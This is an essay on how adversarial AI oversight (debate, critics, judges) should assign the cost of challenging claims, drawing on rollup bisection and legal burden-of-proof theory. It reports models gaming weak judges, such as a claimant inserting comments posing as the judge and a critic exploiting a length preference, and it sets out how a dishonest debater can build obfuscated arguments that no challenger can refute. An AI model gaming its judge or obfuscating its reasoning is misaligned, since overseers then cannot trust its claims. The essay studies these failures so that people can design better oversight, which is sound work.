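# Who should bear the cost of challenging a claim in adversarial AI oversight

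## What a challenge costs and who can be made to pay

Adversarial oversight is a way of checking work that the overseer could not check alone. One AI system, the claimant, makes a claim, such as that a proof holds or that a change to a program does what it should. Another, the challenger, may dispute it. A judge, which can be a person, a model or a simple program, decides between them after looking at only a small part of the argument. Some papers call the claimant the prover or proposer, and the challenger the critic or verifier.

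Adversarial oversight is attractive because the judge can be weaker than the two parties, since the challenger does the hard work of finding an error and the judge only has to check what the challenger found. The costs include the challenger's work, the judge's time, objections that turn out to be wrong, and the days during which nobody can rely on the claim. Whoever designs the system must decide who bears each cost, and that choice affects who challenges claims and which false claims get through. Courts have long had rules for this. Parker (2007), in *Economics of Evidence and Proof*, separates the burden of production (who must come forward with evidence on a disputed fact) from the burden of persuasion (how certain the court must be before it decides). Blockchain engineers have built similar rules into software, with large sums at stake.

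### Debate training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the AI version as a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent answers a question, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of covering everything about beaches and weather, so the judge has less to review.

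The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They tested it in a small experiment where the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take exponentially many steps to solve. Shown a single answer instead of a debate, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. However, the theorem gives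 the debaters unlimited computing power, so it does not account for the effort a challenger needs to find a flaw.

Debate in this sense is mainly a training method. The judge's verdict becomes the debaters' reward, and reinforcement learning makes the behavior that earned more reward more likely. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of adding a challenger when training a model on competition-style math problems. One model played both roles, writing solutions as claimant and attacking them as challenger, while a weaker, fixed model acted as judge. Without a challenger, the claimant learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a challenger, accuracy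 peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because nobody could tell when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

### Optimistic rollups and bisection

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and computing on it is slow and expensive. In an optimistic rollup, an operator instead runs a batch of transactions on its own machines and posts the result to the main chain, usually Ethereum, without proof that it is right. The result stands unless somebody disputes it within a challenge window of roughly seven days, according to *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide in Ethereum's documentation. The operator puts up a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if a challenger shows the result to be wrong. A single honest checker is enough to keep the operator honest (Yee, Song and colleagues, 2022,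 *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling*). The largest of these systems, Arbitrum One, held just over $16 billion in 2026, according to figures in the crypto news site The Defiant.

The main chain acts as judge, but rerunning a whole batch there would take too much computation. Many rollups therefore settle disputes by bisection, which Irving and colleagues had also described for debate. Their example is counting the prime numbers up to some large x. The claimant states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the challenger says which. The claimant then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. In a rollup, the parties halve a computation instead of a range of numbers. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes the end point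 as a single step of execution that the chain can verify by itself.

Each round halves the part of the computation still in dispute, until one step is left for the judge to check. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. A computation of 1,000 steps takes 10 rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and one of a trillion steps takes about 40.

In every round, however, the challenger has to know which half contains the error. For a deterministic program, the challenger can easily find out by rerunning the program and comparing its own midpoint with the claimant's. An argument in words can't be rerun, and a claimant can break a false conclusion into subclaims so hard that the challenger can't find the flaw even when it knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem.

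### Auditing games

In a debate or a rollup, the checking depends on a challenger. An overseer can also start checks itself, often at random, and economists and computer scientists study this as an auditing game. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, have in mind a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without good reason. The hospital has *n* record accesses to watch and can inspect only one. It announces in advance the probability *p* with which it will inspect each of them, and a fine *x* for anyone it catches. An employee who misuses a given record can then expect

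p(Uₐ − x) + (1 − p)Uᵤ

where Uₐ is what the misuse is worth if the hospital inspects that record and Uᵤ what it is worth if the hospital doesn't. The fine costs the hospital something too, whether or not it catches anybody, since people work less well in fear of heavy penalties.

AI safety researchers also use "auditing game" for a different exercise, which tests detection methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify them. In a trial round, the blue team had 40 person-hours for five models. From here on, "auditing game" means the hospital's game, which is about how to divide the costs of checking.

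### Four costs

Finding the error and showing it to the judge is usually the largest cost, and the challenger bears it unless a rule shifts it to someone else. The burden is also uneven because, as Arbitrum's developers note, a dishonest party can make unfounded claims at will while honest parties do the computing. A challenger also has to check correct claims as well as false ones, because it can't tell them apart beforehand. Yee and colleagues describe the resulting "verifier's dilemma", in which challengers who think cheating is rare are tempted to save effort by assuming that somebody else has already checked.

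Judging costs less per dispute but is needed in every one. Irving and colleagues expected human judges to be too expensive for most debates and suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. Shorter debates also save money. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates about code and logic puzzles, without training the debaters, and found that one critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But in two of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate brought no benefit. The challengers in those pairings were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong, and the judges mostly summarized the objections instead of checking them.

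The cost of losing is different because the designer sets it. It may be a forfeited bond, a lower reward or the other side's legal fees. It is often a transfer, which can pay for someone else's work. In the rollups that Ethereum's guide describes, the challenger receives part of a dishonest claimant's bond and the protocol destroys the rest. Otherwise, two colluding parties could stage a sham dispute and get all their money back.

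The delay caused by a dispute costs people who have no part in it. On Arbitrum One, a single dispute can delay everyone's withdrawals to Ethereum by up to a week beyond the normal seven days. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion on the chain. Arbitrum's developers assumed this money could earn 5% a year elsewhere and estimated that an extra week would cost users about $3.27 million.

### Three failures

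Reducing any of these costs could let a false claim stand, lead the judge to reject a true one, or keep the judge from deciding in time.

Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a false claim in training is worse than rejecting a true one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongful rejections roughly unchanged. Their argument seems right as long as wrongful rejections stay uncommon. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the challenger came to win on almost every problem, and a claimant can learn little if it loses whether or not it is right.

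A false claim that stands on a rollup can lead to theft. Base, a rollup incubated by the exchange Coinbase, gave up its optimistic system in May 2026 because withdrawals took at least seven days and somebody had to challenge every bad claim, so a false one could become final if challengers ran out of money. Under the new system, each claim comes with a proof, normally from secure hardware. If a separate cryptographic proof agrees, withdrawals can settle in as little as a day, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Challengers can still dispute a bad proof, but the claimant now pays for some evidence with every claim, even when nobody would have objected.

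Sometimes the honest result of a debate is no decision. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-move debate about a board game that the losing player can prolong beyond 100 moves. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits that the debate is too short to settle the question and can show why. But a debater with a bad case would also want the judge to believe that the debate is too short.

### What a model can pay with

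Bonds and legal fees influence parties that want to keep their money. A model in training has no money, so the cost of a challenge has to be lost reward, a limit on how many words or tokens (the pieces of text that models process) the model may use, or computing time.

In the DeepMind experiments, the judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the claimant, it received 0.75 and the challenger 0.25, so each lost vote lowered a side's reward by an eighth of a point. The model doesn't hold or spend this reward, and it can't go bankrupt. A penalty works only by making the behavior that led to it less likely in later rounds, so it has to follow the behavior it is meant to discourage fairly consistently, over many disputes. A single large fine, which might well deter a company, teaches a model very little.

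When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the challenger wrote longer and longer ones and won by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the challenger's reward in proportion to the excess. This kept the game balanced but left the challenger less room to explain a subtle error.

The developer pays for computing. Debate needed more training steps than the version without a challenger, partly because only about half of each batch trained the claimant. Using two separate models instead of one would have doubled the memory required.

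### A worked case

A single numerical example helps in trying out the rules. Suppose a coding agent has changed a program and claims that the change is correct, supporting the claim with a 1,000-step argument. One such claim in 20 is false, always because of a single wrong step. The costs below are invented, and a unit can stand for money, tokens or computing time.

| Work | Who does it | Cost in units |
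|---|---|---|
| Writing out full support for the claim | Claimant | 1,000 |
| Checking one step | Judge | 10 |
| Finding and showing the error, knowing where to look | Challenger | 200 |
| Finding and showing the error when nobody knows where to look | Challenger | 20,000 |

Without a challenger, the claimant would have to write everything out and the judge would have to check all 1,000 steps, which would take 11,000 units per claim. One claim in 20 is false, so each error caught would take 220,000 units. A challenger that knows where to look can expose a false claim using 210 units, 200 for its own work and 10 for the judge's. If nobody knows where to look, the challenger's search alone takes 20,000 units, nearly twice as many as writing out and checking the whole argument.

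Even in the low-cost case, the challenger can lose by checking claims. Suppose that checking a correct claim also costs 200 units. After 20 claims, the challenger has spent 4,000 units and found, on average, one error. Unless finding that error earns it at least 4,000 units, from the claimant or from whoever runs the system, it does better not to check.

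## Deciding who loses when nothing is shown

If challengers gain too little from checking claims, many claims will meet no objection, and the judge still has to accept or reject them. An optimistic rollup accepts a claim that nobody disputes, while a mathematics journal rejects a theorem submitted without a proof. The default is the outcome when neither side shows anything further, and whoever sets it also decides which side has to do the work.

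Since at least the 1890s, lawyers have argued about which side should lose by default, mostly in accident and contract disputes, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of some fault. An AI challenger is like the plaintiff because it alleges an error in the claimant's work, which makes the claimant like the defendant. The legal literature is about courts, so applying its results to AI is an inference.

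### Two burdens

A party with the burden of production loses if it brings no evidence. The burden of persuasion matters only once the judge has seen evidence and is still unsure. Meeting it requires showing that a claim is "more likely than not" true in most American civil cases, and proving it "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. If a challenger offers no evidence against a program change, the burden of production decides the outcome. The burden of persuasion decides it if the challenger points to a suspicious line and the judge then thinks there is a 40% chance of a bug.

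Courts often shift the burden of production from one party to the other as a case develops (Wright, 2022). They usually do so once a party has made a prima facie case, meaning it has presented enough evidence to win if the other side doesn't answer. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) gives the example of women who say their employer dismissed them because of their sex. If the women show that the employer treated men in similar positions differently, the employer must produce evidence of another reason.

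A presumption assigns the burden at the outset, often because the presumed fact is nearly always true. Courts presume that a letter reached its addressee and that a person missing for seven years is dead, and anyone who disputes either must bring evidence.

Other presumptions put the burden on the party with better access to the facts. In US Tax Court, the taxpayer must produce evidence even though the tax authority is demanding the money, because taxpayers know their own finances. A debtor who says a debt is paid must prove it, since keeping a receipt is easy. An AI claimant that holds the only log of how it wrote and tested a program is in much the same position as the taxpayer.

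Courts never place the burden of production on both parties at once, though Wright sees no reason in logic or policy why they couldn't. Italian law comes close. According to Parisi and Frezza's *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, it presumes that both drivers in a two-vehicle collision were equally negligent, so they share the loss if neither can prove having taken care. A developer could likewise split the training reward when neither side has shown anything. A claimant would then receive half the reward for every false claim whose error nobody could find.

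### Why only one side brings evidence

Hay and Spier explain the assignment of the burden of proof as a way to spend less on evidence. In their model, the court can't investigate and has to rely on the parties. Both parties have access to evidence that settles whether the defendant was negligent, and both know what it contains. They assume the court sees all of this evidence or none of it, reasoning that if one party showed a misleading part, the other would supply the rest. Presenting the evidence costs little enough, compared with what is at stake, that a party will do so whenever it must to win.

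Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, gives a numerical example of this game. The plaintiff is asking for 10, and presenting the evidence costs either party 2. Suppose the plaintiff has the burden of proof. The defendant then never presents the evidence. If it shows he was at fault, he would be spending 2 to help the plaintiff, and if it clears him, he wins without it. The plaintiff therefore presents the evidence when it shows fault, which leaves her with 8 instead of nothing. When it shows no fault, she doesn't present it, since she would spend 2 and still lose.

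If the defendant has the burden of proof, he spends 2 to present the evidence when it clears him, since he would otherwise have to pay 10. When it doesn't clear him, he presents nothing. The plaintiff has no reason to present anything in either case.

Under both rules the party in the right wins. The rules differ in how often somebody has to pay for evidence. With the burden on the plaintiff, she pays whenever there was fault. With the burden on the defendant, he pays whenever there was none. Hay and Spier therefore give the plaintiff the burden if

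P(fault) × plaintiff's cost of showing fault < P(no fault) × defendant's cost of showing no fault

The probabilities are the court's estimates before either side presents evidence, given what it already knows about the case. In one of their illustrations, 90% of people take proper care and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. Setting aside the circumstances of the accident, the comparison is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The plaintiff keeps the burden unless those circumstances are more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care.

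Leaving a surgical instrument inside a patient could change who loses when nothing else is shown, because courts then often require the surgeon to produce evidence of care. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself." A failed operation is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because careful surgeons' operations fail too. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to the forgotten instrument might be a change that makes previously passing tests fail.

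### What a judge can infer from silence

Hay and Spier argue that a defendant doesn't automatically win when nobody shows the court any evidence, even if the court must be more than 50% sure before it holds him liable. Suppose an undisputed videotape shows what happened, both parties know what is on it, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it, so if he doesn't, the court can conclude that he was negligent, whether the law requires 1% certainty or 99%.

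If both parties had expected silence to favor the defendant, the same silence would have shown that he took care. In this sense, the choice of who loses by default is logically independent of how much certainty is required.

The argument depends on the parties having been able to produce the tape. When evidence is imperfect and the parties have unequal access to it, a court can infer less from silence. *Preponderance of Evidence* analyzes such a setting and, ignoring litigation costs, uses one principle to derive both the standard of proof and the best placement of the burden. The two results are compatible, but the setting with imperfect evidence looks more realistic for AI.

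A judge learns more from a challenger's silence when challengers expose false claims more often. The coding agent in the worked case makes one false claim in 20. If challengers exposed nine in ten of its false claims and never got a true one rejected, a claim that survived would have about a 0.5% chance of being false. If they exposed none, the chance would still be 5%, the same as before anyone could object.

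### The coding agent's claim

A challenger that knows where to look can show the agent's error using 200 units, while the claimant needs 1,000 units to write out full support. If 5% of claims are false, evidence takes an average of 0.05 × 200 = 10 units per claim when the burden is on the challenger, and 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 when it is on the claimant. The challenger should clearly carry the burden, even if four in five claims were false.

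When nobody knows where to look, finding the error takes 20,000 units. The comparison is then 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 against 950, so the burden moves to the claimant. But if 4% of claims were false instead of 5%, the figures would be 800 and 960, and the burden would return to the challenger.

The calculation includes 20,000 units of work that hardly any challenger would do. *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay's companion to the joint article, considers parties who are unsure whether they are right. Such a party presents evidence only if its estimated chance of success, multiplied by what it stands to gain, exceeds the cost. A challenger that is certain there is an error but can't locate it would need a reward above 20,000 units. One that knows only that 5% of claims are false would need a reward above 400,000. If the reward is lower, challengers stay silent and every false claim stands.

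Hay therefore adds the cost of mistakes to the cost of evidence. A mistake occurs when the party with the burden is right but doesn't find it worthwhile to prove its case. If challengers never search, the expected cost of mistakes is 0.05 times the harm from one false claim. Making the claimant write everything out would avoid this harm at a cost of 950 units per claim, which is worthwhile if a false claim does more than 19,000 units of harm.

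Counting the judge's time changes this result a good deal. Hay leaves out the court's own costs for simplicity and notes that they are easy to add. In the worked case, full support costs 11,000 units when the judge's checking is included, so the average rises to 0.95 × 11,000 = 10,450 units per claim. A false claim must then do at least 209,000 units of damage before full support is worth requiring. A false claim about software that controls a power station might do that much damage, but one about a change to a website's layout is very unlikely to.

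### When neither side knows who is right

All of these sums except the challenger's required reward assume that each side knows whether the claim is true. For AI systems, this assumption is the most likely to fail. A model may not notice its own mistake in a 1,000-step argument, and a challenger can't know whether there is one before searching. Each side would then have to do its work on every claim. The table compares the average cost of evidence per claim, assuming that the party with the burden always does the work and that searching a correct claim costs as much as finding the error in a false one.

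| Situation | Burden on challenger | Burden on claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Error easy to find, both know whether the claim is true | 10 | 950 |
| Error easy to find, neither knows | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error hard to find, both know whether the claim is true | 1,000 | 950 |
| Error hard to find, neither knows | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Not knowing whether a claim contains an error shrinks the challenger's advantage when errors are easy to find, though the advantage remains large. When errors are hard to find, not knowing turns a near tie into a strong case for putting the burden on the claimant. Counting the judge's time reverses the result only in the near tie, where the argument is obfuscated and both sides know it contains an error but neither can locate it. In that case, putting the burden on the challenger takes about 1,000 units, compared with 10,450 for the claimant. But that saving matters little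 if the challenger gives up and the false claim stands.

Uncertainty also explains why a bare objection shouldn't be enough to shift the burden. Hay first supposes that plaintiffs always know whether they are right and that every case goes to trial. Nobody would then file a losing case, so courts could put the burden on defendants, who would have nothing to prove because every case would be a good one. But plaintiffs who are unsure will sue on a slim chance if the other side has to produce the evidence. Some will also sue knowing that they are wrong, because a defendant who would need to spend 25 on proving his innocence would pay up to 25 to settle.

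Models in training can't pay each other to drop a dispute unless the developer allows it, but they still face uncertainty and still have an incentive to object on a slim chance of winning. If a bare objection obliged the coding agent to write out its whole argument, a challenger could use a single sentence to impose 1,000 units of work on the agent and another 10,000 on the judge. A court would first require the challenger to present a prima facie case. Making the loser pay the winner's costs could also deter such objections, though courts treat that separately from the burden of proof.

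The assumption that evidence comes in one piece also fits AI badly. A judge who sees only a small part of an argument depends on the parties to choose the right part. Hay and Spier rely on the opponent to correct a misleading selection. In a debate this is the challenger's job, but a challenger can't do it if it can't find what is missing.

Even complete evidence may not settle the dispute. Some judges in Elasky and colleagues' tests only summarized the objections, and a challenger that has met its burden of production gains little from a judge that does this.

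### How the default affects the work itself

So far the error rate has been fixed at one claim in 20. But a claimant might work more carefully if it expected its mistakes to be exposed, and that expectation could depend on who has the burden of proof. Hay and Spier find no such effect in their model, provided that the required care is worth its cost. A negligent defendant loses and a careful one wins regardless of who has the burden, so defendants have the same incentive to take care under both rules.

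*Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) shows that this neutrality disappears when proof can fail. Suppose that careful work costs a claimant an extra 100 units and is never wrong, that careless work is wrong one time in five, and that a claimant loses 1,000 units when a challenger proves an error. If challengers prove every error, a careless claimant loses 200 units on average, so being careful is worth the extra 100. If they fail to prove six errors in ten, a careless claimant loses only 80 on average, and being careful is no longer worth it. If challengers can never prove an error, putting the burden of proof on them leaves claimants with no liability.

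In accident law, failures of proof have the opposite effect when the burden is on the accused. A driver who can't prove he took care pays for the accident even if he was careful, which amounts to strict liability. He still has a reason to drive carefully, because careful drivers have fewer accidents.

That last step probably doesn't carry over to AI oversight. A court can see that an accident happened, whoever was at fault. A judge of AI claims often has no such sign that something went wrong, unless, say, the program later crashes. The coding agent can at least avoid a default loss by writing out all 1,000 steps. But a claimant that couldn't prove its true claims any better than its false ones would lose equally often with both, so it would gain nothing by being right.

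Guerra and colleagues add that the effects can reverse if false evidence is easy to produce. Putting the burden of proof on the accused then has the same effect as no liability, because a careless party can fake its proof. The claimant that posed as the judge in the DeepMind experiments had found a way to fake proof. Requiring it to produce more text would not have helped unless somebody examined the text.

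Honest work also takes more resources when the claimant bears the burden of proof. Gómez shows that this burden can weaken the incentive to take care if courts charge a negligent party only for the additional harm that negligence caused. The careful party then has to pay for proof, which offsets part of its gain from being careful. Parisi and Frezza compare the burden to a tax on the activity, which leads people to do less of it. A coding agent that had to spend 1,000 units supporting every correct change might propose fewer changes, or only trivial ones.

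### Judging a rule by the conduct it produces

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation mainly as a way to influence how people act before a dispute. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party maximizes the dispute's effect on that conduct. The law often follows this pattern, though it seems backwards because the first party usually knows more about what it did. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent, while the defendant typically has to prove that the plaintiff's own negligence contributed to the accident. In contract cases, each side has to prove that the other failed to perform.

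Applied to AI, this puts the burden on the challenger whenever the dispute is about the quality of the claimant's work. It would put the burden on the claimant if the dispute were about whether the challenger had objected in bad faith. This assignment does not depend on the cost comparison that Hay and Spier use to decide who bears the burden.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) examines how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes liability, leaving aside the burden of production. He rejects the usual practice of starting from a 50% threshold and raising it when a wrong verdict seems especially bad. Doctors and patients considering surgery weigh its benefit to someone who has the disease against its harm to someone who doesn't, and take the likelihood of each into account. They wouldn't choose surgery merely because the disease was more likely than not.

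For courts, Kaplow also considers how the threshold affects people who have not yet acted. A lower threshold does more to deter harmful conduct, but it also discourages good conduct by people who fear a mistaken verdict, such as doctors who avoid high-risk patients. High stakes alone don't justify a stricter threshold, since they can make both mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions worse. In some settings, a stricter threshold can increase the number of mistaken convictions.

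The same trade-off arises when a developer decides how sure a judge must be of an error before rejecting a claim. If the judge rejects claims on slight suspicion, the claimant may learn to avoid hard problems or hedge everything it says, while requiring near certainty lets carelessness go unpunished. Elasky and colleagues think accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, which favors a fairly low threshold, but they compare the two mistakes only by what each teaches the model. Under Kaplow's approach, the developer would also have to find out which problems the claimant stops attempting.

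When errors are easy to find, Hay and Spier's rule and Sanchirico's principle both put the burden on the challenger, the first because this takes few resources and the second because it does most to improve the claimant's work. When errors are hard to find, Hay and Spier's rule narrowly favors putting the burden on the claimant, while Sanchirico's principle keeps it on the challenger.

On this point the principle seems to give the wrong answer for AI. A dispute can hardly improve the claimant's work if no challenger has the resources to start it, and Guerra and colleagues show how quickly the incentive fades as proof becomes harder. The cost rule is also weak because it treats the error rate as fixed. If claimants learned that nobody could expose their mistakes and the rate rose from 5% to 20%, the comparison would change from 1,000 against 950 to 4,000 against 800. The rule would then clearly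 favor burdening the claimant, but only after the claimant had learned to be careless. Kaplow's threshold doesn't help here because the judge has no evidence to measure against it.

How much conduct should count depends on what the verdict is for. In training, a verdict matters almost entirely because of what the claimant learns from it, so a default that takes more resources but rewards accurate work can be the better one. When a judge is deciding whether to install a particular program change, the resources needed to produce evidence and the harm from a mistake matter more.

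Where errors are hard to find, requiring a prima facie case is a compromise. The claimant would have to produce enough support to make an error findable, and the burden would then pass to the challenger. Base's new system follows the same pattern. For the coding agent, this arrangement is worthwhile only if partial support takes far fewer than the full 1,000 units and shows the challenger where to look.

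## Making the challenger find the error, or the claimant write everything out

A claimant can support its claim with a short outline, but must then defend in more detail whichever part the challenger thinks is false. Or it can write out the whole argument first, so that the challenger only has to point to one bad step. The outline takes far less work as long as the challenger can tell which part is false. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2019 and 2020 that a challenger often can't, even when it knows the conclusion is wrong.

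### Letting the challenger choose

Irving and colleagues proposed the outline rule for debate, under which a debater can win by showing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments. Competitive human debaters, by contrast, lose points for leaving an argument unanswered.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe trying this with people. They took questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

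Free-form debates were unreliable even with able judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and avoided the weak parts of the argument. The researchers then split the debates into rounds. Each debater made two to four short claims, the other objected, and the next round dealt with one of the disputed claims. The winner of the last round won the debate.

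### What cross-examination fixes

The rounds made evasion harder, but debaters could still exploit ambiguous terms. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged step true.

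The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If copies answer consistently, the opponent can tell which part to attack. If they don't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up little of the judge's time. AI models are easy to copy, but human debaters can't be copied, so they went back to an earlier round when an answer was unexpected.

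Cross-examination establishes what a claimant means, but it doesn't reveal which of the claimant's statements is false. A claimant that doesn't know where its error is can answer every question consistently.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

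Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this kind of argument "obfuscated". As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest claimant says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. At least one of the ranges must contain one. If the challenger could always pick a range that does, the claimant would have to split that range again, and the challenger would find a factor within about 2,000 rounds.

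Factoring a number of this size was still out of reach in November 2026. The largest RSA number publicly factored has 896 bits, according to *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026). The best known method for ordinary computers is still the general number field sieve (*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, 2026), whose running time grows faster than any polynomial. Researchers still widely believe that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time, though a large, reliable quantum computer could factor them quickly.

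Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is known to be hard. Their construction in formal logic has no such giveaway. To support any statement X, the claimant picks another statement D that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. D implies X.
2. If D implies X, then X.

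Together these prove X. If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether D is true. (In logic, "D implies X" is false only when D is true and X is false.)

Now suppose the claimant wants to defend a false statement F. It first claims A and "A implies F," where A has a 50% chance of being true. It then supports A using a statement B, and "A implies F" using a statement C. This produces four subclaims, of which exactly one is false:

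| If A is | and | the false subclaim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| True | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| True | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

If nobody knows whether A, B and C are true, each of the four subclaims is equally likely to be the false one. The claimant can keep splitting, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, about as many as the steps in the coding agent's argument. A challenger choosing at random then has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The claimant doesn't know where the error is either, so producing the argument takes it very little work.

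### Why the judge can't tell who is right

In the OpenAI debates, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that when both debaters argue for an answer, the dishonest one can at least force a draw. This default therefore rewards obfuscation, because the dishonest debater should have lost.

The opposite default would reject an argument whenever the challenger insists that it contains an error somewhere. An honest claimant with a long argument would then lose to a spurious objection. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument, a claimant who says that it is very probably sound, and a challenger who says that it contains an error but can't say where. Checking a step would rarely help the judge tell the two apart, because all the steps in the honest argument are right and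 so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

Suppose a judge initially thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one bad step. Checking 20 steps at random takes 200 units and has a 2% chance of finding the bad step, if there is one. If all 20 are fine, the judge should be 50.5% confident that the argument is sound. To have a 90% chance of finding a bad step, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

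Honest arguments don't look much simpler, either. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, each had around 30 statements before it was half written. The debaters' confidence at the end points differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%), so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

The judge could still draw Hay and Spier's inference from the challenger's silence if there were good reason to think the challenger would have found any error. But someone has to explain that reason in a way the judge can follow, and an expert's sense of which arguments are easy to check comes from seeing many examples and is hard to convey in a debate.

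Neither default is safe for training. Claimants learn to obfuscate if unrefuted arguments stand. Letting unexplained objections succeed teaches challengers to object to everything and claimants to avoid questions that need long answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described the problem as an area of active research. One proposal, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still has the claimant give an outline but asks the challenger for probabilities instead of asking it to locate the error.

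### Making the claimant write everything out

Barnes and Christiano noted a simpler remedy. With enough computing power to check most of the steps, both debaters could write out their entire proofs and a trained model could look for flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, keep the written-out argument but leave the search for flaws to the challenger:

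1. The claimant writes down every step of its argument or computation.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the disputed one follows. If it does, the claimant wins, and otherwise the challenger does.

The challenger no longer has to guess where to look, because it can work through the same steps and compare its results with the claimant's. This takes about as much computing as the claimant used. Both sides' work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of that number and includes a fixed number of human judgments. The honest side can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

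In the factoring example, a claimant who says that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out a failed division for every possible factor up to the number's square root, about 10³⁰⁸. An honest claimant can show that the number isn't prime by writing out one of the quick tests, which takes a few thousand multiplications. The logic construction fails as well, because it ends in subclaims that nobody can check in one step, so the claimant would have to keep supporting them.

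Under the rule, a coding agent must document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The table applies the rule to the worked case, where neither side knows beforehand whether the claim is true. It assumes that an outline takes 0 units, that the claimant spends 1 unit writing each step, and that the challenger can check a written step for 1 unit. It leaves out the 10 units the judge spends on each dispute.

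| Rule | Units per claim, error easy to find | Units per claim, error hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant gives an outline, challenger searches | 200 | 20,000 |
| Claimant writes everything out, challenger reads it | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Claimant writes everything out, judge reads it | 11,000 | 11,000 |

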